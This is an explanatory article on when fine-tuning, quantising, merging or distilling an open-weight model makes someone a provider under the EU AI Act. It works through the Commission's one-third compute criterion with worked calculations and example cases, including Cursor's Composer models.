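# When publishing a modified open-weight model makes someone a provider under the EU AI Act

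## Why is it unclear whether a fine-tuner is a provider?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Since 2 August 2025, it has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), which are broad models, such as large language models, that other companies build products on. These duties are easiest to apply to a company that trains a model from scratch and offers it to customers, and harder to apply to the many people who modify someone else's finished model and publish the result.

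Suppose a developer in Toronto downloads Qwen2.5-7B, a language model that the Chinese company Alibaba has released to the public. She trains it further on forty thousand question-and-answer pairs about tenancy law, renames it and uploads it to Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, where anyone in the EU can download it. Alibaba did nearly all of the training, but she chose the new data, ran the last stage and put her name on the page. No article of the Act specifies whether she is now the provider of a GPAI model, with legal duties of her own.

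Qwen2.5-7B is an open-weight model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a company that publishes them lets others run and alter the model on their own machines. The Toronto developer used fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on new data, usually far less than the original training used. A variant that needs less computing power leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. A merge combines the weights of two or more models arithmetically, without further training. Quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so the model needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. Each method produces a derivative of the original model.

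People publish derivatives in very large numbers. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, traced family relations among the models on Hugging Face as of 3 February 2026. They found 243,502 fine-tuned models, 270,177 adapters, 124,908 quantised models and 14,455 merges, against 61,386 base models. A single release can have several kinds of derivative. For example, IBM's Granite 3.1 language model had eighteen direct derivatives, consisting of five fine-tunes and thirteen quantisations (*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, 2025).

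The number of derivatives depends on what one counts as a derivative. For Qwen alone, Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000 in March, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. By August its count was 151,448 and growing by roughly 180 to 210 a day, according to a later Hugging Face report quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research. Fortune (2026) reported that month that Alibaba's own count was above 300,000.

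None of these totals is a count of possible providers. Wei and colleagues included descendants of BERT and GPT-2, old models far too small to fall under this part of the Act, and about half of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads. The people affected are often individuals. Hugging Face attributes 39% of downloads in 2025 to independent developers, up from 17% before 2022, and says many of them quantise, adapt and redistribute other people's base models.

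### What the Act defines

Article 3(63) defines a GPAI model as an AI model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different downstream systems or applications. The definition applies regardless of how the model is brought to market, but it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(6) separately excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research from the Act.

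That definition contains no numerical threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit for counting training computation) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data takes roughly that much computation, and recital 98 of the Act also uses one billion parameters as a marker of generality.

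The criterion is only indicative, and the Commission allows exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not a GPAI model if it can only transcribe speech, and a model below the compute threshold might be one if it is unusually capable. A modified model that can do only one task well might therefore not count as a GPAI model either. Most fine-tuned chat models are probably not that narrow, since even the tenancy-law model can presumably still write a poem or a Python script.

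Under Article 3(3), a provider is any person or organisation, including a public authority, that develops a GPAI model or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or brand, whether paid or free. Article 2(1) covers providers who place models on the EU market from anywhere in the world. The Toronto developer could therefore be a provider even though she is an individual, lives in Canada and gives her model away. She released it under her own name. Whether her upload counts as placing on the market, which means a first supply in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, is a separate question. The more immediate problem is that the Act does not define "develops", and it is far from obvious that adjusting Alibaba's model counts as developing one.

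### Where the text runs out

Two recitals are relevant here. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before an EU law's articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals don't create duties themselves.

According to recital 97, GPAI models may be "modified or fine-tuned into new models". If a fine-tune is a new model, the fine-tuner is presumably its developer. On this reading, every published fine-tune of a GPAI model has a new provider as soon as it reaches the EU market, regardless of how long the change took.

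Recital 109 says that when someone modifies or fine-tunes a model, the provider's obligations should be "limited to that modification or fine-tuning", for example by adding information about the changes and the new training data to the existing documentation. This makes sense only if some modifiers do have provider obligations. It also makes the first reading much less burdensome, because a fine-tuner would have to document her own forty thousand examples rather than account for everything Alibaba did. But the recital doesn't specify which modifiers have these obligations.

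One could also read the Act the other way, so that a lightly fine-tuned version of Alibaba's model is still Alibaba's model, and Alibaba is its only provider. This reading spares hobbyists a provider's obligations. But taken to the extreme, it would also let a company completely retrain an open-weight model, with new data and new capabilities, while the only legal provider was the original developer, which knew nothing of the changes. Neither extreme is attractive, and the Act's articles don't set a threshold between them.

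The Act distinguishes AI systems, which are finished applications, from the models inside them. Under Article 25, someone who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system becomes its provider. Article 3(23) defines that term only for changes to systems, and the Act has no equivalent rule for models.

In the July 2025 text of its guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that the Act does not specify when a "downstream modifier", an actor distinct from the original provider and not working on its behalf, becomes the provider of the modified model. The Commission takes a position between the two readings. A modifier becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative sign is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Fine-tuning on forty thousand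 short examples uses far less than that. Control over the weights may help to decide who did the modifying, which can be harder to tell when a customer fine-tunes through a company's online interface than when she has the weights on her own disk.

The Commission's guidelines give the Toronto developer a fairly reassuring answer. How far she can rely on it depends on what obligations she would have if it were wrong and how much legal weight the guidelines carry.

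### What a provider owes

Articles 53 and 54 contain five basic duties. The Commission, following recital 109, narrows the first four for a modifier who has become a provider. The fifth, the duty to appoint a representative, applies to her as it does to any other provider.

| Duty | What it involves | What a modifier must cover | Removed by the open-source exemption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, Article 53(1)(a) | A record of training, testing and evaluation results, for the authorities on request | The modification | Yes |
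| Information for downstream firms, Article 53(1)(b) | Documentation for companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems | The modification | Yes |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | A policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining | The data used in the modification | No |
| Training-data summary, Article 53(1)(d) | A public summary of the content used for training | The data used in the modification | No |
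| Authorised representative, Article 54 | For providers outside the EU, a representative in the EU, appointed before the model reaches the market | The full duty | Yes |

The exemption in the last column comes from Articles 53(2) and 54(6), and it has conditions that a casual uploader can easily miss. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission accepts terms that require attribution or require people to redistribute the model under the same or comparable terms. Licences that allow only research or only non-commercial use do not qualify. A hobbyist who chooses a non-commercial licence, for example to keep companies from profiting, would therefore have more obligations as a provider than one who places no restrictions on use.

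Acceptable-use rules can also disqualify a model from the exemption, although the guide *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules (2025)*, on Hugging Face's site, says the Commission allows specific and proportionate restrictions aimed at serious safety risks. The guide lists OLMo 2 as a model that qualifies and Meta's Llama 3-8B as one that does not. A fine-tuner generally cannot discard the original model's terms, so someone who builds on Llama probably starts outside the exemption.

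The weights must also be public, together with information on the model's architecture and how to use it, so an upload with an empty description page may not meet this condition. The provider must not monetise the model. Under the guide, monetisation includes not only charging a price but also requiring people to buy support or training to get the model, showing them advertisements on a platform the developer hosts, or collecting their personal data as a condition of access. Under recital 103, putting a model in an open repository is not in itself monetisation.

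The legislators exempted open-source providers from the transparency duties because published weights and documentation already make a model fairly transparent. These providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission reasons that an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright. For example, anyone can download Qwen2.5-7B and inspect every weight without learning which books or websites it was trained on.

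Under a permissive licence, the Toronto developer would therefore have at most two duties, both covering only her forty thousand question-and-answer pairs. If she wrote the pairs herself, she could meet both duties in an afternoon. If she scraped them from law firms' websites, her copyright policy would have to address any opt-outs those firms had declared. If she charged for the model or restricted its use, all five duties would apply, including finding a representative in the EU, which may be the most burdensome for a private person.

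The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers of these models must meet every obligation in the table. Article 55 also requires them to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

### How much the guidelines are worth

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page describes the guidelines as "not legally binding". They set out the Commission's interpretation of the Act, which it has committed to follow in enforcement, but it also insists on judging each case individually and expects to revise the text as technology and the market change. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

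Although the guidelines are not binding, they matter in practice because only the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces these duties. A fine-tuner who falls well short of meeting the Commission's compute-based test therefore has little reason to expect an enforcement case. But the Court could interpret recital 97 more literally than the Commission does, or reject the test because the Act's articles don't directly support it. The guidelines would not protect the fine-tuner then. They also cover only the AI Act, so someone who is not a provider under them may still face a claim under copyright or liability law.

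The Commission has only been able to enforce the duties, including by fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025 as a draft whose content it had approved, C(2025) 5045. The adopted text, C(2025) 7719, reportedly followed on 19 November 2025 with different paragraph numbers, so a paragraph reference in a commentary from the summer of 2025 may lead to the wrong passage in the later version.

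The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, but did not close this gap. The regulation reworded the definition of "safety component" in Article 3 and added definitions for small and mid-sized companies. It left the definitions of provider and GPAI model unchanged and did not amend Articles 53 and 54. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, also shows no change to the definition of provider. The regulation rewrote parts of Article 25 to add detail on what the first provider of an AI system must hand over when somebody else takes over that role, but it added no equivalent for models.

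## How much training makes a modifier a provider?

Under the Commission's test, a modifier becomes a provider by significantly changing how general or capable the model is, or how much systemic risk it poses. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original training compute as its indicator of such a change. The test is in paragraphs 59 and 60 of the later version of the guidelines.

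The European Commission takes the standard from the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type. A fine-tuner would struggle to apply this standard on her own, since she would have to measure what had changed in the model and decide whether the change was significant. But she can work out her compute from her training logs.

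The one-third criterion is only indicative, so a modifier that stays below it could still become a provider. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) treats significant change as the overarching rule and describes two ways for a business to handle the uncertainty. A cautious business documents every modification as if the duties applied. A more pragmatic one assumes that they apply only if it has clearly altered the model's behaviour, generality or risks, or has crossed the compute threshold, and accepts that it may have to defend that view. The test in the European Commission's *General FAQ* is closer to a fixed rule, under which modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. That is reassuring for anyone far below the threshold, although the FAQ is no more binding than the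 guidelines.

### Counting tokens

For large language models of the standard dense type, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the Commission accepts a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 comes from adding the operations each token requires per parameter: about two when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software calculates how to correct the weights.

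For example, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens uses 6 × (8×10^9) × (15×10^12) = 7.2×10^23 FLOP, so the threshold for a modifier is a third of that, or 2.4×10^23 FLOP. Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, on 1 billion tokens uses 4.8×10^19 FLOP, or one fifteen-thousandth of the original compute. The modifier would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold.

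That is a third of 15 trillion, and the match is no accident. The modifier and the original developer train the same number of parameters, so the parameters cancel:

6 × P × (new tokens) > ⅓ × 6 × P × (original tokens)

new tokens > ⅓ × (original tokens)

For ordinary full fine-tuning, the test therefore compares token counts. Each pass over the same data adds to the count. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer ran 61 billion tokens through a model 164 times, which the Commission counts as about 10 trillion tokens.

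The Commission made the threshold relative so that a model's size would not matter. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes ten times as much compute as training a 7-billion-parameter model on them. Under a fixed FLOP threshold, people who modify large models would therefore reach it after training on far fewer tokens. A relative threshold is lower for a small model, but training that model also takes proportionally less compute, so the threshold gives nobody a reason to avoid small models.

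The number of new training tokens that makes a modifier a provider depends on the length of the original training, not on the model's size. The Commission's annex includes a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained on 12 trillion tokens and a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion. A modifier becomes a provider at 4 trillion new tokens for the larger model and at 12 trillion for the smaller one. The Commission cites no experiments to show that 8 trillion new tokens would change the larger model significantly but not the smaller one, or that the fraction should be a third. It says only that it expects a modification of this size to change the model significantly and to involve a lot of new data, which is what the documentation and copyright duties are about.

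The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion. It describes the criterion as primarily forward-looking, since more modifiers may become providers as they use more compute.

### When the original compute is unknown

Some developers publish neither their token counts nor their hardware use. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission replaces the relative threshold with a fixed one. The fixed threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP for a model without systemic risk and a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

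In the example, the fallback lowers the threshold from 5 trillion tokens to about 0.7 trillion. The fallback is almost always stricter, because an original model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP has a relative threshold above a third of 10^23 FLOP. It also brings back the effect of model size that the Commission wanted to remove. For example, a modifier of a 70-billion-parameter model would reach the fallback threshold at about 80 billion tokens.

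A modifier therefore has good reason to estimate the original model's training compute, and the Commission accepts any method if she believes the result is accurate within 30%. If she knows the original developer's hardware use but not its token count, she can multiply the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips achieved.

The Toronto developer would not need any of this. Her forty thousand question-and-answer pairs, at perhaps 500 tokens each, come to 20 million tokens. Even under the fallback, the threshold for a 7-billion-parameter model is nearly 800 billion tokens, about forty thousand times as many.

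### The stricter proposal of April 2025

The fallback resembles the rule the Commission first considered for everyone. In its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, the European Commission's AI Office proposed to treat models as general-purpose from 10^22 FLOP and to presume that a modifier was a provider if the modification used at least a third of that, roughly 3×10^21 FLOP. This threshold was the same for every ordinary model, however much compute the original had used. In the example, it would have been reached at about 70 billion tokens.

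The table compares the rules for the 8-billion-parameter model. The last column converts compute into hours on one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, using the speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its annex.

| | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | 4.8×10^19 | 1 billion | 27 |
| April 2025 proposal | 3.3×10^21 | 70 billion | 1,900 |
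| Fallback | 3.3×10^22 | 0.7 trillion | 19,000 |
| One-third criterion | 2.4×10^23 | 5 trillion | 135,000 |

A small company with a single eight-chip server would have reached the April threshold in about ten days, but would need nearly two years to reach the current one.

The Commission raised the general-purpose threshold tenfold because academic groups and non-profits had trained several of the smaller models among its original examples only for research. It decided that these models did not represent what the Act should cover. It doesn't explicitly say why it replaced the fixed threshold for modifiers with a relative one, but the reason is probably its argument that models of all sizes should be treated equally. Under the fixed threshold proposed in April, someone modifying a 70-billion-parameter model would have become a provider after training it on only 8 billion tokens.

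The threshold's legal status changed too. In April the AI Office proposed presuming that a modifier who crossed it was a provider, which would have left her to show why she was not. Crossing it is now an "indicative criterion", as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025). Orrick mistakenly describes the April threshold as a third of the original model's compute; the consultation paper gives the fixed figure.

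### What follows from crossing the line

A modifier who becomes the provider of an ordinary GPAI model takes on the duties described in the previous section, but the documentation, copyright policy and data summary only have to cover the modification. In the example, the modifier would have to account for her 5 trillion tokens but not the original 15 trillion.

It is less clear when these duties start if the original model predates August 2025, since its own provider then has until August 2027 to comply. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) argues that a third party who significantly changes such a model after August 2025 gets no extra time for the modification. Endal and colleagues consider the point unclear. Clifford Chance's reading seems workable, because the modifier only has to document her own work and doesn't need the original provider's paperwork.

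The consequences are much heavier if the original is a model with systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model also has capabilities on a par with those of the most advanced models, and the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties. She must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criterion or learning that she will meet it, which may be before training ends. The notification must include her compute estimate, to two significant figures, and how she calculated it. She can argue that her model poses no systemic risk, but the duties continue while the Commission considers her argument. The Commission does not accept safety measures as a reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk class.

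The Commission's reason is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. In its April paper, the AI Office said the modifier would have to assess the risks of the whole modified model from scratch, using whatever information was available about the original. The July text doesn't repeat that statement, but it applies the systemic-risk duties without limiting them to the modification. Few people will ever be in this position, because even for an original just above 10^25 FLOP, a modifier would need about 1.9 million H100 hours to reach the threshold.

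### Several modifiers in a row

Modified models are often modified again, and the Commission's section on modifiers does not cover this. Suppose three unrelated companies modify the 8-billion-parameter model one after another, and each trains it on 2 trillion tokens before publishing the result. Together they have added 6 trillion tokens, or 40% of the original training, but each company has added only about 13%, well below a third.

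The criterion refers to the compute "used for the modification". On the most literal reading, each company is therefore assessed separately against the model it downloaded, and none of them is a provider. The threshold may even rise with each modification. If the original compute includes the compute from earlier modifications, the second company starts from a model with 17 trillion tokens of training and reaches the threshold at 5.7 trillion, and the third reaches it at 6.3 trillion. A company training on 5.5 trillion tokens would then become a provider if it started from the base model, but not if it started from the first company's derivative.

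This fits poorly with the general standard, since the last model in the chain may differ significantly from the one the original provider documented. But if the whole chain were added up, the third company would become a provider mainly because of what two unrelated companies had done. Recital 109 would still limit its duties to its own modification, so the other 4 trillion tokens would remain undocumented. The literal reading is probably better for unrelated companies.

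This argument is much less convincing when a single company splits one long training run into three uploads. The Commission could reasonably treat the stages as one modification, because otherwise anyone could avoid the criterion by publishing more often. The same applies to companies that act on each other's behalf.

For hobbyists the problem is theoretical, because it would take 5,000 successive fine-tunes of 1 billion tokens each to add a third of the original training.

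### Passing 10^25 FLOP below the one-third line

A model can also enter the systemic-risk class without its modifier meeting the criterion. Suppose the original model was trained with 9×10^24 FLOP, just under the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and a modifier adds 2×10^24. She has used 22% of the original compute, so the criterion suggests that she is not a provider. But the Commission counts the original training towards the modified model's cumulative compute, which is therefore 1.1×10^25 FLOP, and the Act presumes that the model has systemic risk.

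The original provider never had to assess that risk, because its own model was below 10^25 FLOP. In April the AI Office proposed a separate condition for this situation, because otherwise nobody would have assessed the risk. It would have presumed that the modifier was the provider of a model with systemic risk if the combined compute passed 10^25 FLOP and she knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, how much compute the original had used. The July text's section on modifiers doesn't include this condition, and the Commission doesn't explain why.

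Under the general standard, a significant change in systemic risk is enough to make a modifier a provider. The Commission could argue that moving a model into the systemic-risk class is such a change, whatever share of compute the modification took. The modifier could reply that the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption about capabilities, and that the modified model is barely more capable than the original. Both arguments are reasonable, so a company in this position would be wise to contact the AI Office before publishing.

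The gap is narrow for a single modification, because adding a third or less to a model's training compute can carry it past 10^25 FLOP only if the original used more than 7.5×10^24. A series of modifiers, each building on the last one's model, could pass that threshold from a lower starting point.

### A company that crossed the line

At least one company has gone far past a third. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, built its models Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026), Cursor first continued Kimi's training on a large dataset, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding tasks and the training software rewards good solutions.

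Cursor says on its *Composer* product page that its own additional training accounts for 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5. That leaves 15% for Moonshot's original model, so Cursor used between five and six times the original compute, or about seventeen times what the criterion requires. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, as putting the base model's share of Composer 2's compute at about a quarter, which means Cursor used about three times the original compute.

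Cursor may not count compute the way the Commission does. For ordinary models, the Commission includes only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks, and the Commission doesn't specify whether that counts. Cursor would still exceed the threshold with Composer 2.5 if only a tenth of its compute counted.

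Cursor also seems to be a modifier in its own right. It did the training for its own product and sells the result under its own name, although Moonshot described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Cursor does not publish the weights, so the open-source exemption would not cover it.

Composer 2.5 may even belong to the systemic-risk class. If Kimi K2.5 accounts for 15% of the total training compute, the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP once Kimi's share exceeds 1.5×10^24. Kimi uses only 32 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters for each token. Using that number in the formula, Moonshot would have reached 1.5×10^24 FLOP after training on about 8 trillion tokens. That is a small number of tokens for a recent model, given that the Commission's annex includes a model with only 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens.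 Because Cursor meets the one-third criterion, the gap described above would not protect it.

Cursor's best defence might be that Composer is not a general-purpose model. In the April paper, the AI Office gave a model trained only on code as an example of one that might be too narrow. In the July text, the Commission gives no such example and states that "text" includes code. Composer also started as a general model and can still answer questions and write plans, so the defence is far from certain. It may also not be available for long. Cursor announced in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, and it would be the original developer of that model.

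## Do merges, quantisations and other cheap changes count?

Quantising a model or merging two models by averaging their weights normally takes no training, so neither makes anyone a provider under the one-third criterion. The answer is less certain under the Commission's general standard, because a change that takes almost no compute can still significantly change what a model does.

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission says that distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. Distillation trains a model to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger one. The Commission treats everything the original provider does to a model after starting the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle. If Alibaba publishes a four-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B, the Commission does not consider it a new model, and Alibaba only has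 to keep its existing documentation up to date. Under the April 2025 draft, a provider's changes to its own model could have produced a new one, but Orrick notes that the compute threshold now applies only to downstream actors.

If someone other than the original provider makes the change, the Commission says that "different considerations apply" and refers to its section on downstream modifiers. That section names fine-tuning as one way of modifying a model but doesn't mention the other three techniques. A four-bit version of an Alibaba model is therefore part of that model if Alibaba makes it, but may count as a modification if a volunteer does.

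### Quantisation and adapters

Developers usually release a model's weights as 16-bit numbers. To make a four-bit version, a program typically divides the weights into small groups, finds a scale for each group and rounds every weight to one of sixteen values. The 8-billion-parameter model from the previous section shrinks from about 16 gigabytes to between 4 and 5, so it fits on an ordinary gaming laptop.

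Quantisation uses no training compute in the usual sense, since the model learns nothing from new data. One could argue that rounding a weight is one of the parameter updates that the Commission counts, but at ten operations per weight that would come to 8×10^10 FLOP, and the one-third threshold for this model is 2.4×10^23 FLOP. Some methods also run sample text through the model to find out which weights need the most careful rounding. A sample of 250,000 tokens takes about 4×10^15 FLOP, roughly one sixty-millionth of the threshold.

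Quantisation-aware training, by contrast, is real training, so the usual formula applies. The software simulates the rounding while the model trains, so that the weights settle on values that still work well after rounding. Training on 10 billion tokens would take 4.8×10^20 FLOP, or 0.07% of the original compute. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, so training with eight-bit numbers does not lower the count.

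Training an adapter takes about two-thirds as much compute as updating all the model's weights on the same data, even though the adapter may have only a few million parameters. The software still has to run every token through the whole model and pass the corrections back through it. It skips only the calculation of changes to the original weights, which reduces the compute from about six operations per parameter and token to about four. Someone training an adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model would therefore need about 7.5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, instead of 5 trillion.

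Eight-bit versions usually perform almost as well as the original. Four-bit versions perform somewhat worse, and at three bits or fewer the losses can be severe, especially in small models. Performance can also drop more in one area, such as long documents or less common languages, than the average score suggests.

The Commission could still, in principle, find that quantisation is a significant change, because its standard doesn't require capabilities to increase. A two-bit version that can no longer do arithmetic or write Portuguese has arguably changed significantly. But the Blue Guide refers to changes that aim to alter the product, and people who quantise a model want its performance to stay the same. If quantisation damages the model enough, the result may no longer be general-purpose, and then nobody is the provider of a GPAI model.

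A better argument for counting quantisation is that it extends a model's reach, which is part of how Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk. Quantisation lets people run large models on hardware that could not run them before. For an open-weight model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, this could matter more than a small loss of accuracy. However, the Act also ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and quantisation adds no capabilities. The original provider can also easily foresee that people will quantise its published weights, and can include this in its own risk assessment.

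For an ordinary model, finding that the volunteer is a provider would achieve very little, because under a permissive licence her remaining duties would cover only her modification, which used little or no data.

### Merges

The simplest kind of merge averages the corresponding weights of two models with the same architecture. This works best if both are fine-tunes of the same base model, because their weights are still close together. Models that different developers trained from scratch usually organise what they have learned differently, so averaging their weights tends to work badly.

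The European Commission defines training compute in two ways, which give very different results for merges. For ordinary GPAI models, it counts only compute that directly updates the weights. For models with systemic risk, and to decide whether a model belongs in that class, it counts the cumulative compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, explicitly including the compute that trained any weights combined in a merge.

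The table applies both definitions to two merges. One combines two fine-tunes of the 8-billion-parameter model, each trained on 1 billion tokens. The other is hypothetical and combines two separately trained models of that size, each of which took 7.2×10^23 FLOP to train.

| | Two fine-tunes of one base | Two separately trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the weights | 1.6×10^10 FLOP | 1.6×10^10 FLOP |
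| Averaging, as a share of the original compute | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Cumulative compute of the merged model | 7.2×10^23 FLOP | 1.4×10^24 FLOP |
| Training that the second model contributes, as a share of the first model's | About 1/15,000 | 100% |

The cumulative figure for the fine-tunes is based on the assumption that the shared base model's compute counts once. That seems right, because its developer trained it only once. If it were counted again for each fine-tune, a merge of ten light fine-tunes would appear to have ten times the base model's compute.

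Under the narrow definition, neither merge uses close to a third of the original model's training compute. The merge of fine-tunes would stay far below a third even if the Commission added the second fine-tune's training. The merge of separate models is harder to judge, because half of its input comes from a training run as large as the original's. If that run counted as part of the modification, the person merging would have used 100% of the original compute and would be a provider. But the run updated the parameters of a different model, and she used almost no compute herself, so the narrow definition probably excludes it. This is an interpretation of the Commission's annex, which gives no worked example of a merge.

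The result could change for very large models. Suppose the two separately trained models each used 2×10^25 FLOP and therefore already belong to the systemic-risk class. The cumulative definition now applies, and the merged model's total is 4×10^25 FLOP. The Commission's wording allows two readings. On the first, the second model's 2×10^25 FLOP is compute used for the modification, and whoever made the merge takes on the full systemic-risk duties. On the second, the rule about combined weights only concerns the total for the finished model, and the modification itself still uses almost no compute.

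Merging two models with 6×10^24 FLOP each could also produce a model with 1.2×10^25 FLOP, which the Act would presume to have systemic risk even though it presumed this of neither parent. The presumption seems weak here, since averaging weights doesn't have the same effect as another 6×10^24 FLOP of training. But the merge leaves the same gap as a modification that passes 10^25 FLOP without meeting the one-third criterion.

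Under the general standard, merges are easier to challenge than quantised copies. People often merge models to combine their abilities, for example a fine-tune for medicine and one for Polish. If the merged model answers medical questions in Polish much better than either parent, its capabilities have changed, although perhaps not significantly for a model that was already general-purpose.

### Distillation

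Distillation requires training, but the Commission excludes the compute that trained the parent model, even from the cumulative count. It includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 answers with the parent model and trains on the best 10, she has to count the compute for all 100.

If the student model starts as another developer's open-weight model, distillation is in effect fine-tuning, and the one-third criterion presumably applies to the student's original training compute. A developer who trains the student from scratch isn't a modifier, but she is the provider if the student is a GPAI model and she places it on the EU market.

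Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would generally treat a distilled model as new, with full provider duties, because it may reason less reliably or make things up more often than its parent. They would also presume that it inherits its parent's generality, even if its own compute is below the threshold for GPAI models. The Commission has no such presumption, but it could reach a similar result through its exception for unusually capable models.

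### Small changes with large effects

The main objection to the one-third criterion is that the amount of compute a modifier uses is a poor guide to how much the model changes. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites work by Davidson and colleagues that compared improvements made after training with the extra training compute needed for the same gain. Most of the techniques improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so it would have been below a thirtieth of the threshold. Some of the techniques, such as better prompts, don't change the weights.

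Cheap fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes unintentionally. Even when the safeguards still work, new training data can give the model different biases and risks, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out.

The Act's rule for high-risk AI systems is more sensitive to such changes. Under that rule, a "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a retailer that uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants. If its HR department changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, the risks may shift even though the code and training data stay the same. It is still uncertain whether this counts as a substantial modification,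 but the answer does not depend on compute.

That rule would be hard to copy for GPAI models because it depends on comparing the modified system with one already assessed for a specific purpose. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually lack such a baseline. The models inside them lack one too, since they go through no conformity assessment and have no single intended purpose.

### Adding a scan of consequences

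Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the compute threshold and adding a second test. They begin by ranking the ways of customising a model, from light to heavy:

- using the model unchanged, with carefully written prompts
- adjusting settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are
- retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model answers with the help of documents that a program looks up for each question
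- custom chatbots that combine prompts and retrieval
- fine-tuning, including adapters and reinforcement learning
- distillation

The list leaves out merging and quantisation, so it's unclear how the proposal would treat most of the cheap changes on Hugging Face. The ranking is also a poor guide to risk, as the paper acknowledges, because even a small fine-tune can change a model's behaviour unexpectedly.

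Under their test, a modifier becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original compute, or if a structured review of possible consequences, which they call consequence scanning, reveals major new risks. They take the method from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering technique that ranks possible failures by severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. A modifier could still avoid provider status with extensive evidence that the risks have not changed.

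Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would usually pass the review. Fine-tuning on news reports that contain personal data might not, because the model could start generating claims that real people committed crimes. Retrieval from an ordinary company archive would pass, but retrieval from a nuclear regulator's files probably would not. Under this approach, liability law would cover most failures of retrieval systems, because the fault lies in the system, not the model. One example is a maintenance assistant that endangers workers by citing an outdated manual.

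This test is clearly better than using FLOP alone. Most quantised copies probably would not count under it. A merge would count if one parent had dangerous abilities that the other lacked, even though the merge used almost no compute.

The hybrid test gives developers less certainty, because Hacker and Holweg want a scan even for minor fine-tunes, and the person doing the scan has to decide which risks are major. The Toronto developer can show from her token count that she is far below a third. Under the hybrid test she would also have to consider whether bad tenancy advice is a major risk, and a regulator might disagree with her answer. Their article appeared in December 2025 but responds to the AI Office's April proposal, so it doesn't take account of the final guidelines.

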